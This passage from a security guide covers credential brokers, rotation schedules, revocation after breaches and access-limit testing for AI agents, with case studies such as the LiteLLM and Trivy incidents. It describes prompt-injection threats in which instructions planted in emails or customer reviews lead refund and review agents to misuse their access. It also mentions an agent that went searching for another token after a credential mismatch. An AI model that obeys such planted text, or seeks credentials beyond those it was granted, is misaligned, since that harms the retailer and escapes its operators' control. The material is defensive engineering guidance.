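Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate access uses it on behalf of someone who has none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the question should be whether the right person authorised this particular action, rather than whether the agent holds a credential. The refund agent could pass every check in its rule and still refund parcels that had arrived. With 20 refunds a day at $50 each, planted instructions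 could cost the retailer $1,000 a day.

The retailer can reduce that loss by having the broker check the courier's records before it allows a refund. An instruction in an email can't change those records. The broker then needs a read-only credential for the courier, and the retailer has another rule to maintain. The rule will still allow some misuse, such as refunding a lost parcel that the retailer has already replaced.

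A broker also concentrates risk. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a high-value target, and Hartman cites the example of LiteLLM, which attackers compromised in March 2026 and which holds keys for many AI services. A broker that can read or issue other credentials belongs in tier 1 of the ranking used for the retailer's inventory, even if its rules for agents are narrow.

Separate brokers limit what one break-in exposes. *Caging the Agents* describes a small proxy beside each agent. An intruder who takes over one proxy doesn't get the other agents' credentials, as long as each proxy holds only its own agent's.

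The broker can also be split into separate parts. In Hartman's design, one component decides whether to allow a request but holds no credentials, and another issues credentials only when the first has signed an approval. Anthropic similarly keeps the credentials for Claude Tag, its agent for Slack, in a store separate from the proxy. An intruder inside such a proxy could still see any credential that passed through it.

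The credentials behind the broker should therefore also be narrow and, where the service allows it, short-lived. Zandi and colleagues argue that a vault makes a long-lived token harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen. They are promoting an alternative to vaults, but the point is sound. Short lifetimes protect less against an intruder who stays inside the broker, because the intruder can keep requesting new tokens.

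### When a broker is worth its cost

Brokers rarely add enough delay to matter. CapSeal's delay is far too small to notice beside a model's response time, and Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the main burden is operational. Someone has to run and patch the broker, write a rule for each task and update the rule when an API changes. If the broker fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

A company can buy one instead. Kong, which sells API management software, made its Token Vault generally available on 9 November, according to *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* (Mitchell, 2026). Token Vault supplies credentials when an agent needs them, without giving the agent the underlying secret. Buying saves development work, but the company still has to write the rules. If the vendor hosts the product, the questions about third-party integrations also apply to it.

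A broker is worth using when the service issues only broad or long-lived credentials, the agent reads content from outsiders, and misuse would do serious harm. All three are true of the refund agent. A broker also makes sense for a company with many agents that use the same services, because the team can write and log the rules in one place.

Narrowing a credential is enough when the service can issue a short-lived one that permits little more than the task requires. If the warehouse repair agent logs in through workload identity federation, it has no long-lived key to hide, and a broker would mostly repeat limits that the warehouse already enforces. The same is true of the build job's read-only token.

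The model-provider keys fall in between. A thief could use one to spend the retailer's money but not to access its data, and the spending cap limits the loss. A small proxy that adds only these keys to requests would be a reasonable later project.

The support assistant can keep its separate mailbox, since a broker would need cooperation from the assistant's vendor. The retailer should set up the broker before giving the refund agent any access to payments. If an engineer has already tested the agent with the real payment key, the team should replace that key, because a copy in an old settings file would let the agent bypass the broker's rules.

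## Replacing credentials on a schedule

Once the payment key is behind the broker, the retailer still has to limit how long a stolen copy would work. The key never expires by itself, so the team has to replace it, and refunds must continue in the meantime. The usual solution is an overlap, a period in which the old and new credentials both work:

1. Find every program and person that uses the credential.
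2. Create a second credential with the same permissions or fewer.
3. Move the users across one at a time, and check that each still works.
4. Confirm from the issuing service's records that nothing is still using the old credential.
5. Disable the old credential without deleting it.
6. Wait for longer than the longest normal gap between uses.
7. Delete the old credential.

A stolen copy of the secret keeps working until step 5, but the team shouldn't rush to that step. HashiCorp's *Identify, prevent, and manage leaked secrets* warns that changing a secret can bring down another system that uses it. HashiCorp, which makes the secret store Vault, suggests checking the store's access rules to see which teams and applications can read the secret. Those rules won't show a copy pasted into a script, so step 4 matters even after a careful search.

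### A cloud access key

The retailer's administrator key is due for replacement in 40 days, which leaves time for the whole procedure. The team knows that a script uses the key to set up new servers, but nobody remembers that a billing report also uses it on the first of each month.

AWS allows two access keys per user, so the team deletes any disabled key left over from the last rotation and creates a new one. Ilac's *How to Rotate Access Keys for IAM Users* notes that AWS shows the new secret only once, so the team stores it immediately. On the 5th, the team moves the script to the new key.

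AWS records when each key was last used, and the old key now looks idle. Cloudaware suggests waiting several days and checking again, but that would still miss a report that runs monthly. The team disables the old key on the 12th, and the report fails on the first of the next month. The team can switch a disabled key back on, but not a deleted one, so it restores the report within minutes. It then gives the report its own key, which can only read bills, and disables the old one again.

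### A database password with two accounts

A database account usually has one password, so the old and new passwords can't both work at the same time. AWS's *Lambda function rotation strategies* describes two ways to handle this.

The simpler method is to change the password and then update the copy in the secret store. Open connections stay open, but a login between the two steps may fail, so programs need to retry. AWS considers this method appropriate for most uses. It suits the retailer's promotion job because the job logs in to the shop's database only at night, so the team can change the password at noon.

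The live shop logs in all day from several servers, so it gets two accounts with the same permissions, `shop_a` and `shop_b`. While the shop uses `shop_a`, a rotation program sets a new password for `shop_b` and makes `shop_b` the current login in the secret store. Servers still using `shop_a` keep working until they next fetch the login. At the next rotation, the program sets a new password for `shop_a` and makes it the current login again.

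If the team narrows one account's permissions, it has to narrow the other's too, or the shop will regain the old permissions at the next swap. The rotation program needs a database administrator's login to create the second account, so no agent should be able to reach that program.

Alternating between two accounts keeps each password valid for longer than the rotation interval. If the team swaps accounts every 30 days, each password is in use for 30 days and then stays valid for another 30 while its account is idle. A password that leaks at a random moment while in use will work for another 45 days on average, compared with 15 for a single account on the same schedule. The team can remove most of this extra time by locking the idle account a day after each swap, once every server has moved to the other account, and unlocking it at the next swap.

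### A token-signing key

The retailer also signs the tokens that partner shops use to look up its stock, using the private half of a signing key. Its stock servers check each signature with the public half. None of the retailer's agents can reach the signing key, but the retailer still needs to replace it on a schedule. Tokens last an hour, and the servers download the list of accepted public halves once a day.

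If the team replaced both halves at once, servers with the old list would reject new tokens, and servers with the new list would reject old tokens that still had time to run. The public halves therefore have to overlap:

| Time | What the team does | Public halves the servers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Adds the new public half to the list | Old, and new once each server downloads the list |
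| Tuesday 09:00 | Starts signing with the new private half and destroys the old one | Both |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Removes the old public half, since the last token signed with the old key has expired | New, and old until each server downloads the list |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Nothing | New only |

The team should allow a few extra minutes at each stage in case clocks are out of sync. Each token includes an identifier for its key, so a server with both public keys can pick the right one.

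Servers have to accept the old public key until the tokens signed with the old private key expire, but they shouldn't accept it for much longer. Someone who has stolen the old private key can forge tokens with any expiry date, and those tokens will work until every server stops accepting the old public key, which here happens on Wednesday morning.

### Credentials created for each job

The team can avoid most of this work by having a secret store create a new credential when each job starts. HashiCorp calls these credentials *dynamic credentials*, and its Vault software can create them for several databases and the major clouds.

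Suppose the retailer uses Vault for the promotion job. The job proves its identity to Vault, which creates a new database account that can read only the order figures and gives the job the account's name and password. Vault removes the account when the job ends, or when the time limit runs out if the job crashes, so a password leaked from last night's log no longer works this morning. Each run also has its own account, so the database's log shows which run made a query, and the team can cut off one run without disturbing the others.

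Temporary accounts created by Vault work with databases that accept only passwords, unlike workload identity federation. But Vault needs an issuing credential, a login that can create accounts, and jobs can't start while Vault is down. The accounts' time limit also has to exceed the longest normal run, or Vault will cut off slow jobs.

### Agents that keep the old value

A nightly job can fetch its credentials each time it runs, but an agent that runs for days may load a credential at the start and keep it in memory. After a rotation, that agent's calls fail even though its process looks healthy. *Agent Credential Rotation*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co, says teams may notice only when users tell them that bug reports are no longer becoming tickets. The post gives typical token lifetimes of one hour for Google, about eight for GitHub and twelve for Slack, so an agent connected to all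 three has no single time to refresh them.

Restarting the agent after a rotation would give it the new login but could lose its work. *Rotate database credentials without restarting containers* (Joy) describes a program that caches its database login. If the database returns the error code for a failed login, the program fetches the current login from the secret store and reconnects. Other errors don't trigger this. If the team alternates between two database accounts, the program can also fetch the login whenever the cache expires, which avoids failed logins as long as the cache expires before the team locks the idle account.

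This code should run outside the AI model. The PocketOS agent went looking for another token because it hit a credential mismatch, so it is safer if the model never has to deal with one. If the new login fails too, the program should stop the task and alert someone. It shouldn't fetch a new credential when a service refuses a request for lack of permission, since the replacement will normally have the same scope.

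A broker makes rotation easier still, because the team updates the credential in one place and the agent has no copy that can go out of date.

### What a shorter life is worth

Suppose a team replaces a credential every *T* days, and the credential leaks at a random moment. Its remaining life is equally likely to be anything between zero and *T*, so the average is *T*/2. A thief who first uses it after a delay *d* will succeed if more than *d* remained when it leaked:

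chance that it still works = 1 − *d*/*T* if *d* is less than *T*, and 0 otherwise

Recent attacks suggest that *d* can be very short. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, to search GitHub for application secrets. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, someone at a single network address signed in to organisations' accounts with stolen credentials that were still valid. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee about Microsoft's findings, reports that in one case an agent began taking data from a secret store five minutes after its search started, and that it took about 28 seconds to correct some requests that had failed because they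 used the wrong API version.

The five minutes start when the search begins, and the secret may have been public for months by then, so five minutes is close to a worst case for the delay after a leak. The table also includes a delay of 15 hours, about the time between the first leak from Hugging Face's worker and the agents' login to its internal database.

| Replaced every | Average life left | Still works after 5 minutes | After 15 hours | After 30 days |
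|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.996% | 99.3% | 67% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 99.99% | 98% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 99.7% | 38% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing a key every 90 days does almost nothing against a fast thief. It helps against slow ones, such as the thieves in the 2024 Snowflake attacks, who used some stolen passwords that were years old. To keep a thief's chance of success at or below 50%, the time between replacements can be at most twice the time the thief needs to use the key. That means replacing it every ten minutes for a thief who needs five minutes, or every two weeks for one who needs a week.

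The formula understates the risk of theft from running jobs, because these thefts don't happen at random moments. Malware that steals a one-hour token as a job starts gets nearly the full hour, so the token will always still work five minutes later, whereas the formula gives a 92% chance.

The formula also assumes that the credential leaks only once. An intruder who can still read the secret store gets each replacement as the team adds it. Rotation may not end access that a thief already has. Database connections stay open after a password change, and a thief who has used the stolen credential to create another can keep using the second one.

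### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many leaked credentials go years without being replaced. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found on public GitHub in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. Just over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

GitGuardian also reports that 66% of the credentials found in 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Almost a quarter of the newest group had already stopped working, while only about one in twelve of the surviving 2022 credentials stopped working during 2025. This suggests that owners who don't act soon after a leak rarely act later, although the groups may differ in other ways.

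GitGuardian says many teams choose not to replace credentials because they fear outages. These teams have copied credentials into build settings, container images and several repositories, and shared them with vendors, so replacing one could break something that still uses it.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming figures. Its sample also covers only credentials it could test automatically, and some probably belong to abandoned projects or test accounts where a thief could do little. But retesting the same credentials directly shows how many still work, and the results are good evidence that people often don't disable a working credential even several years after it is published.

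### The dispute over routine rotation

AWS's *How do I securely manage IAM access keys?* recommends replacing access keys at least every 90 days. One reason is that people are more likely to have mishandled an older key. The introduction to Ilac's walkthrough adds that replacing keys regularly tests the procedure, so doing it is never frightening. This is a good answer to the fear of outages that GitGuardian describes.

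Replacing credentials on a schedule can also cut off attackers when the owner missed a theft or didn't finish dealing with it. In May 2026 attackers used GitHub Actions secrets stolen from Microsoft to publish malicious Python packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft apparently never replaced those secrets, and that the same attackers seem to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories. With a schedule, Microsoft would have replaced the secrets eventually, though perhaps not before the second attack.

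Opponents of routine rotation sometimes cite NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which forbids services from requiring periodic password changes but requires them to force a change if there is evidence of compromise. In an FAQ on an earlier edition, NIST explained that people alter their old passwords in predictable ways, so an attacker who knows the old one can often guess the new one. People may also choose a weaker password if they expect to use it only briefly.

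Those reasons don't apply to most machine credentials. NIST defines a password as a secret that a person chooses or receives and then memorises or records, whereas a rotation program can generate a long random value unrelated to the last one. The advice is relevant to one common case, a database password that an engineer made up and typed into a pipeline. The team should replace it with a random value rather than ask the engineer to invent a new one every quarter.

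A stronger objection is that the effort should go into removing static credentials. AWS warns developers against using IAM users, the accounts that hold these access keys, for purpose-built software or real data, and recommends federation instead. GitGuardian wants automated rotation for secrets that have to exist, but it also sees short-lived, identity-based access as the long-term answer. Moving a job to federation removes its key permanently, so the team no longer has to rotate it every 90 days and risk breaking something each time.

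Removing keys is a better use of time than rotating them wherever the service supports it. Removal can't replace rotation entirely, because some services, like the retailer's payment provider, issue only static keys, and federation depends on signing keys that someone has to replace. Changing hundreds of minor keys by hand every 90 days is the hardest practice to defend, because it barely slows a fast thief and takes time the team could spend removing keys.

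### Choosing an interval

The team should use a credential issued for each job wherever it can, with a lifetime slightly longer than the longest normal run. For static credentials that remain, the harm tier can set the longest acceptable interval:

| Tier | Best arrangement | Longest interval for a static credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Issues or reads other credentials | Signing keys in hardware, and administrator logins that last one session | 7 days |
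| 2. Changes what others run | One credential per job | 30 days |
| 3. Destroys data and its backups | One credential per job, after approval | 30 days |
| 4. Reads sensitive data in bulk | One credential per job | 90 days |
| 5. Everything else | The shortest lifetime that needs no extra work | 1 year |

These intervals are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose others. Replacing credentials weekly is practical only if software does it, so the team should automate the procedure before shortening the interval. The one-year limit is looser than AWS's advice, on the assumption that the team will use the time saved to remove keys that are more dangerous. If a database uses alternating accounts, the team should either lock the idle account or halve the interval.

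The team should replace a credential before its scheduled date if someone who could read it leaves the company or if the team suspects it has been stolen.

The retailer's most urgent change is to the administrator key, because a 90-day interval is far too long for tier 1. Instead of using that key, engineers can log in for a single session, and the server script can use a narrower role. The payment key belongs in tier 3 because it can send money to any bank account, so the team replaces it every 30 days. Only the broker has that key, so only the broker needs to switch to the new one. If the provider doesn't allow two keys at once, the broker can hold refund requests for the few minutes the change takes.

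## Revoking credentials after misuse

After misuse, the team disables the old credential before it has a replacement, because keeping the old one active during the changeover, as in scheduled rotation, would give the intruder more time.

### The emergency order

Suppose the review pipeline's agent had followed instructions planted in a customer review before the retailer limited its store token. A stranger could then have read every secret in the store, including the administrator key and the hosting token. The team would respond in this order:

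1. Stop the agent and cut its machine off from the network.
2. Disable the issuing credentials, here the store token and the administrator key.
3. End live sessions, including temporary cloud logins and open database connections.
4. Replace the downstream credentials, meaning those the intruder could have read or created with the issuing ones. Do this from a clean machine.
5. Search for accounts, keys and grants that someone created during the misuse.
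6. Restore service.

Stopping the agent takes seconds and may prevent further damage. The team also has to pause the scheduler, or it will restart the agent that night. Nobody should wipe the machine yet, because its memory and logs may show which credentials the intruder took.

A thief who has copied the credentials to another computer can keep using them after the agent is stopped, so the team next disables the credentials that can issue new ones, such as the administrator key. If the team ended sessions first, the thief could use that key to open new sessions. To disable the key, the team needs an emergency administrator account that no agent, pipeline or everyday laptop can reach.

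The team must create the new credentials on a clean machine, because malware on an engineer's laptop could copy each one as the engineer creates it. The search in step 5 is needed because, as CloudSEK's *CI/CD Credential Exposure* (2026) warns, attackers create new identities so that replacing the stolen key doesn't lock them out. The team should look for new cloud users, roles and keys, and for new repositories, deploy keys and workflow changes on the code host. The search has to cover the whole period since the credential could first have leaked, which may begin months before the alarm. If the search finds another issuing credential, the team goes back to step 2.

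CloudSEK, a security vendor, recommends a slightly different order: the build platform's tokens and sessions, then cloud keys, code-host credentials, signing keys and the credentials of other services. It puts signing keys fourth because users need the new public key before the old one stops working. That makes sense for a key that signs software packages, since a thief also needs a way to publish the packages. But a thief can get into accounts with a stolen token-signing key alone, so that key belongs in step 2, even though disabling it will log everyone out.

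The team restores jobs one at a time on freshly built machines. Meanwhile, it should keep recording attempts to use the disabled credentials, because each attempt comes either from a job the team forgot or from someone who still has a copy.

### Replacing secrets too early

Suppose an engineer starts with step 4, replacing the hosting token at 09:00 and saving the new one in the secret store. The intruder's store token still works, so the intruder reads the new hosting token at 09:05. By noon the engineer has replaced every secret in the store, and the intruder has the current version of each. The retailer is now worse off because the team believes the incident is over.

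Something similar may have happened in March 2026 to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that Aqua Security maintains. According to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup in late February and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced credentials, but the attackers kept some access through credentials that still worked.

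On 19 March the attackers used a service account called `aqua-bot` to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's main GitHub action to code that stole credentials. Aqua Security says the attack was contained about three hours after it began, but its own list of affected periods shows the action was still exposed until 05:40 UTC the next day. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

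Mondoo's *CVE 2026 33634* suggests how the attackers could have kept their access after 1 March. The team didn't revoke all the credentials at once, and replacing them took a few days. A token that still worked could have let the attackers read new secrets as the team created them. The UAE Cyber Security Council also blames the team's incomplete, staged replacement of the credentials.

Aqua's account fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the team overlooked some old credentials. A better inventory would have prevented that oversight, while preventing the theft of new secrets requires cutting off access before replacing anything. In either case, narrower permissions for the `aqua-bot` account would have limited the damage. If it had been unable to move existing tags or start a release without someone's approval, the attackers would have needed another credential to do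 so.

The attack then spread to LiteLLM, the gateway that holds keys for many AI services. LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy to scan for security problems. On 24 March, two malicious LiteLLM versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* attributes the compromise to Trivy but does not present this as confirmed. The attacker seems to have bypassed the release workflow and uploaded the packages directly, possibly through a maintainer's PyPI account.

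BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that an outside researcher, Rami McCarthy, also linked LiteLLM's build pipeline to the Trivy attack, and CloudSEK adds that the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version. Trivy is a scanner and doesn't need a publishing credential. If LiteLLM had run it in a job that couldn't read one, the malicious version would have had much less to steal.

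CloudSEK estimates that the two LiteLLM releases potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines. The number of confirmed thefts could be far smaller.

### What revocation stops, and what it leaves running

Disabling a credential often leaves the intruder with other access obtained through it. The table shows the usual behaviour, using AWS for the two cloud credentials and Kubernetes for the cluster token.

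| Credential and first action | What stops at once | What can last until expiry | Extra step that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key: disable it | New requests made with the key | Temporary sessions that someone already opened with it | Deny all actions to the key's user, and end the sessions of every role the key could use |
| Temporary cloud session: disable the key that opened it | Nothing in the session itself | The session, often for an hour, or up to 12 hours for a role | Add a rule to the role that denies every session issued before now |
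| Signed token: cancel it at the issuer | Nothing at servers that check only the signature | The token | Make servers check a list of cancelled tokens, or stop accepting the key that signed it |
| OAuth refresh token: revoke it | Requests for new access tokens | Access tokens already issued, if the service doesn't check back with the issuer | Revoke the access tokens too, or block the app at the service |
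| GitHub App key: delete it | Requests for new installation tokens, which the app uses to reach repositories | Installation tokens already issued, for up to an hour | Suspend the app's installation, or revoke each token |
| Cluster service-account token: delete the pod or stored secret it depends on | Use of that token in the cluster, usually within a minute or so | Tokens that don't depend on that pod or secret, and any token at an outside service that checks only the signature | Delete the service account and create a new one, then block the old identity at outside services |
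| Database password: change it | New logins with the old password | Open connections, which may have no expiry at all | Lock the account and close its connections |

The cloud access key is the easiest to misjudge, because disabling it doesn't end role sessions already opened with it. Suppose a thief uses the administrator key to open a 12-hour role session at 14:00, and the team disables the key at 14:10. The key now fails every test, but the thief can keep working until 02:00. If the team adds the rule against older sessions at 14:12, the thief's access ends within moments.

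That rule also cuts off every legitimate job using the role, which must then log in again. The rule doesn't prevent new sessions, so the team disables issuing credentials first.

Some of the extra steps also disrupt legitimate work. Rejecting a signing key invalidates every token signed with it. The retailer's stock servers would keep accepting the old key for up to a day unless the team forced them to download the new key list. Suspending a GitHub App stops all its work in that organisation. Vendors also change credential lifetimes and defaults, so the team should check each row against current documentation and write down the exact steps before it needs them.

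### The key LiteLLM meant to revoke

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers published another malicious version in October. They got in with a key that the company had already decided to revoke.

Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on 27 May someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a system that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

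The agent system needed a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. LiteLLM had given it a full-scope token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker took the token and gained control of every repository. Within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker had run workflows that stole two engineers' tokens and had deleted the records of those runs.

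LiteLLM normally required a special account tied to a device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to redirect the release pipeline to a malicious repository, then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The stricter rule might not have helped, since Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it.

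If the token could only have opened pull requests in the repositories where the agents worked, the attacker could not have changed the release pipeline. Revoking the master key in May would have kept the attacker from reaching any GitHub token this way. Overwriting the commit didn't achieve that, because the key still worked for anyone who had already copied it. A team should mark a revocation as finished only after someone has tried the old credential and seen it fail.

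The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Each issuing credential should therefore have at least two people who can disable it and can be reached at any hour.

LiteLLM locked its public registries, then removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and vendors. Two days later, it replaced the key that signs its container images. In November, it announced that it had stopped using a stored signing key for its releases.

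Zeabur, a small hosting platform, made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale when it replaced its credentials after a breach in August but missed its administrator tokens. Those tokens never expired and hadn't changed since January 2024. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 14 and 15 October an intruder used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur plans to close by the end of the year.

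### How fast is fast enough?

In September 2026 Google described a financially motivated group that used a system of AI agents to take thousands of credentials from other organisations. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that criminals will favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to." Even if the agents took only 2,000 credentials in six hours, they averaged one every 11 seconds.

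SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the group broke into one organisation's cloud account and ran the agents from there. The agents fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate and could have passed an address restriction. This is another reason to cut the network connection first.

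The whole campaign lasted six hours, so a team that took six hours to finish revoking credentials would probably be too late for most of them. The October LiteLLM attack gives a better basis for a target time for revocation. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that people downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they could reach.

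LiteLLM took about an hour and 20 minutes to notice the malicious version. A user who learned of it then would have had a little over three hours before those attempts began. A reasonable target is therefore to disable credentials that can issue others and end live sessions within 30 minutes of the alarm, and, within three hours, to disable everything else the intruder could have reached.

This target won't stop the fastest thieves, who can use a stolen secret within minutes, but it limits how many credentials they have time to use. The deadline is for disabling credentials, and jobs may have to wait longer for replacement credentials.

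### Two hundred credentials and four people

Suppose a company larger than the retailer finds that an intruder has read 200 downstream credentials. Four engineers take 30 minutes to stop the agent, disable the issuing credentials and end live sessions.

An engineer needs 3 minutes to disable a credential by hand and another 12 to create, install and test its replacement. With automation, a script handles 180 of the 200 credentials while the engineers do the other 20, which belong to services that don't support automated changes. In both cases, 2% of the replacements fail, and each failure takes one engineer 45 minutes to fix. Searching for planted accounts takes all four engineers an hour.

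| Stage | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent, disable issuing credentials, end sessions | 30 min | 30 min |
| Disable 200 downstream credentials | 150 min | 15 min |
| Replace and test them | 600 min | 60 min |
| Fix four failed replacements | 45 min | 45 min |
| Search for planted accounts, keys and grants | 60 min | 60 min |
| **Every stolen credential disabled after** | **3 h** | **45 min** |
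| **Everything finished after** | **14 h 45 min** | **3 h 30 min** |

Working by hand, the team barely meets the three-hour target. But the work then continues for almost 12 hours, long enough that tired engineers would probably make more mistakes than assumed in the example.

The engineers might prefer to disable and replace each credential before starting the next. Each job would then lose access for only 12 minutes, compared with more than six hours on average if they disable all 200 first. But the last stolen credential would keep working for almost 13 hours after the alarm. A compromise is to disable everything in the upper harm tiers at once and handle the rest one at a time. The engineers can leave a key that posts chat messages until later if disabling it would stop the warehouse from shipping orders.

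One engineer should start looking for a planted administrator account as soon as the issuing credentials are disabled. Otherwise, a team working by hand wouldn't begin that search until more than 13 hours after the alarm. The total time stays about the same if the other engineers take on that engineer's share of the credential replacements.

A mistake in the automated script could break 180 jobs instead of one. The team can reduce this risk by letting the script disable every credential, then testing replacement on a few minor ones before it replaces the rest. The script's login can also issue credentials, so no agent should be able to reach it.

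### Replace everything, or only what the logs show?

The same team might check its logs first and find signs that the intruder used only 30 of the 200 credentials. Disabling and replacing those 30 by hand would take less than two hours instead of twelve and a half. At the same failure rate, the team could expect fewer than one broken replacement instead of four.

The drawback is the 170 credentials it leaves alone. If there is a 1% chance that the intruder has each one, and those chances are independent, the chance that they have at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰, or about 82%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because someone who can read one secret in a store can often read them all. That makes it more likely that the intruder has none of the 170, but also more likely that a wrong guess leaves many of them exposed.

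Logs may not show which credentials were stolen. They may record that someone opened a secret store but not which secrets the person read, and an intruder with enough access can delete the logs, as the attacker did with LiteLLM's run records. A stolen credential may also leave no trace until someone uses it. CloudSEK cites an FBI advisory from July 2026, which warned that criminals connected to the Trivy attack would probably use credentials long after collecting them.

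Recent cases favour replacing every credential. Trivy, Zeabur and LiteLLM all suffered later attacks after an incomplete clean-up. Hugging Face replaced every credential its infrastructure used, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass rotation among the measures that worked there. But the post-mortem appeared only two weeks after the intrusion, too soon to show that the attacker had no remaining access. The published cases are also a biased sample, because a company whose targeted clean-up succeeds has little reason to publish an account of it.

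Mass replacement is disruptive. Heaton reports that in October Railway, the hosting company PocketOS used, found that an intruder might have read its customers' environment variables, so it paused all deployments and told every customer to replace every variable. Many of those customers may have lost nothing, but each had to do the work and risk breaking something.

A sensible response is to replace every credential that the compromised machine, account or secret store could reach, whether or not the logs show that anyone took it. With an inventory of each credential's reach, the team can list them in minutes. Replacing just some of them is reasonable only if the service logs every read of every secret and the intruder couldn't have altered those logs. The retailer hardly needs to choose among the eight credentials on its original list, because four people could replace them all in about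 half an hour.

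## Testing whether the reduction worked

The retailer has now narrowed, replaced or hidden most of the credentials its agents could reach. To check that these changes worked, a reviewer should ask for records of forbidden requests that each service refused. Each record should include the date, the machine and account that sent the request, the service's exact reply and the matching entry in the service's log. The reviewer also needs to see a permitted request from the same machine and account succeed, so that a broken connection isn't mistaken for a restriction.

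The team has to repeat the tests, since access can expand again without causing an error. OpenAI's president, Brockman, says in *The Defender's Window* that the company tests continuously. A small team can test once a month and after any change to a role, workflow or integration.

### Five tests and how each can mislead

| Test | Pass | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| List the credentials an agent can read or request | The list matches what the task needs and includes a dummy that the tester planted | The scan ran under an engineer's account, or covered only files |
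| Attempt forbidden actions | The service refuses each one for lack of permission | The token had expired, the target didn't exist, or the model declined to try |
| Request a release credential from an unapproved branch | The request fails, and the approved release job still gets a credential | The test job lacked permission to ask, or the trust rule now refuses every job |
| Use the old key after rotation | Many requests fail, from more than one region | One request fails |
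| Time a revocation drill | For an issuing credential, the last session ends within 30 minutes of the alarm | The clock started when an engineer opened the instructions |

The first two tests have to run where the agent runs, under its account and started in the usual way. The simplest method is to add a temporary script to the real job. A script should attempt the forbidden actions too, because a model that declines to delete a table shows nothing about whether the database would have allowed it. Each action should do no damage if the limit turns out to be missing:

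| Where the test runs | Forbidden action | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's job | Push an empty commit to a test branch under the same rule as the main branch | Push to an ordinary side branch |
| Worker that loads reviews | Read a dummy secret in the store | Fetch the warehouse login |
| Orders repair agent | Drop an empty table in the live schema | Read the staging tables |
| Refund agent | Send one cent to the retailer's own bank account | Refund one cent on a test order |
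| Support assistant | Read a test message in the original mailbox | Read a test message in its new mailbox |

The retailer can't run a script on the assistant vendor's servers, so it gives a test app the same grant and runs the script there. It also has to confirm that each rule covers the real resource as well as the test one.

An access attempt that fails for an unrelated reason can make a credential limit look effective. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had small language models try to steal records from a mock service. In one run the agents got no records, but all 90 of their export requests had gone to an address that didn't exist. Ghifiardi therefore relied on explicit refusals in the log.

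For the branch test, the team pushes a workflow to a side branch with two jobs that request the release role. One job names no environment, so AWS should refuse its request under the corrected trust rule. The other names the production environment, whose rules should stop the job before it starts. The team should run both jobs in every repository, because GitHub applies an organisation's custom subject format only to repositories that have opted in.

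A deleted key can fail on one request and work again a second later. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) deleted ten Google API keys and kept sending requests with each. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes because the deletion took time to spread across Google's servers. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Deleted Google service account keys stopped working within about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the API key delay, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

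If 5% of requests still succeed, a single request will miss the live key 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it, the tester needs to send 59 requests (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05), assuming each one reaches a server at random. At Leon's rate of three to five requests a second, that takes under 20 seconds. The tester should then keep going until every request has failed for several minutes.

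### Timing a revocation drill

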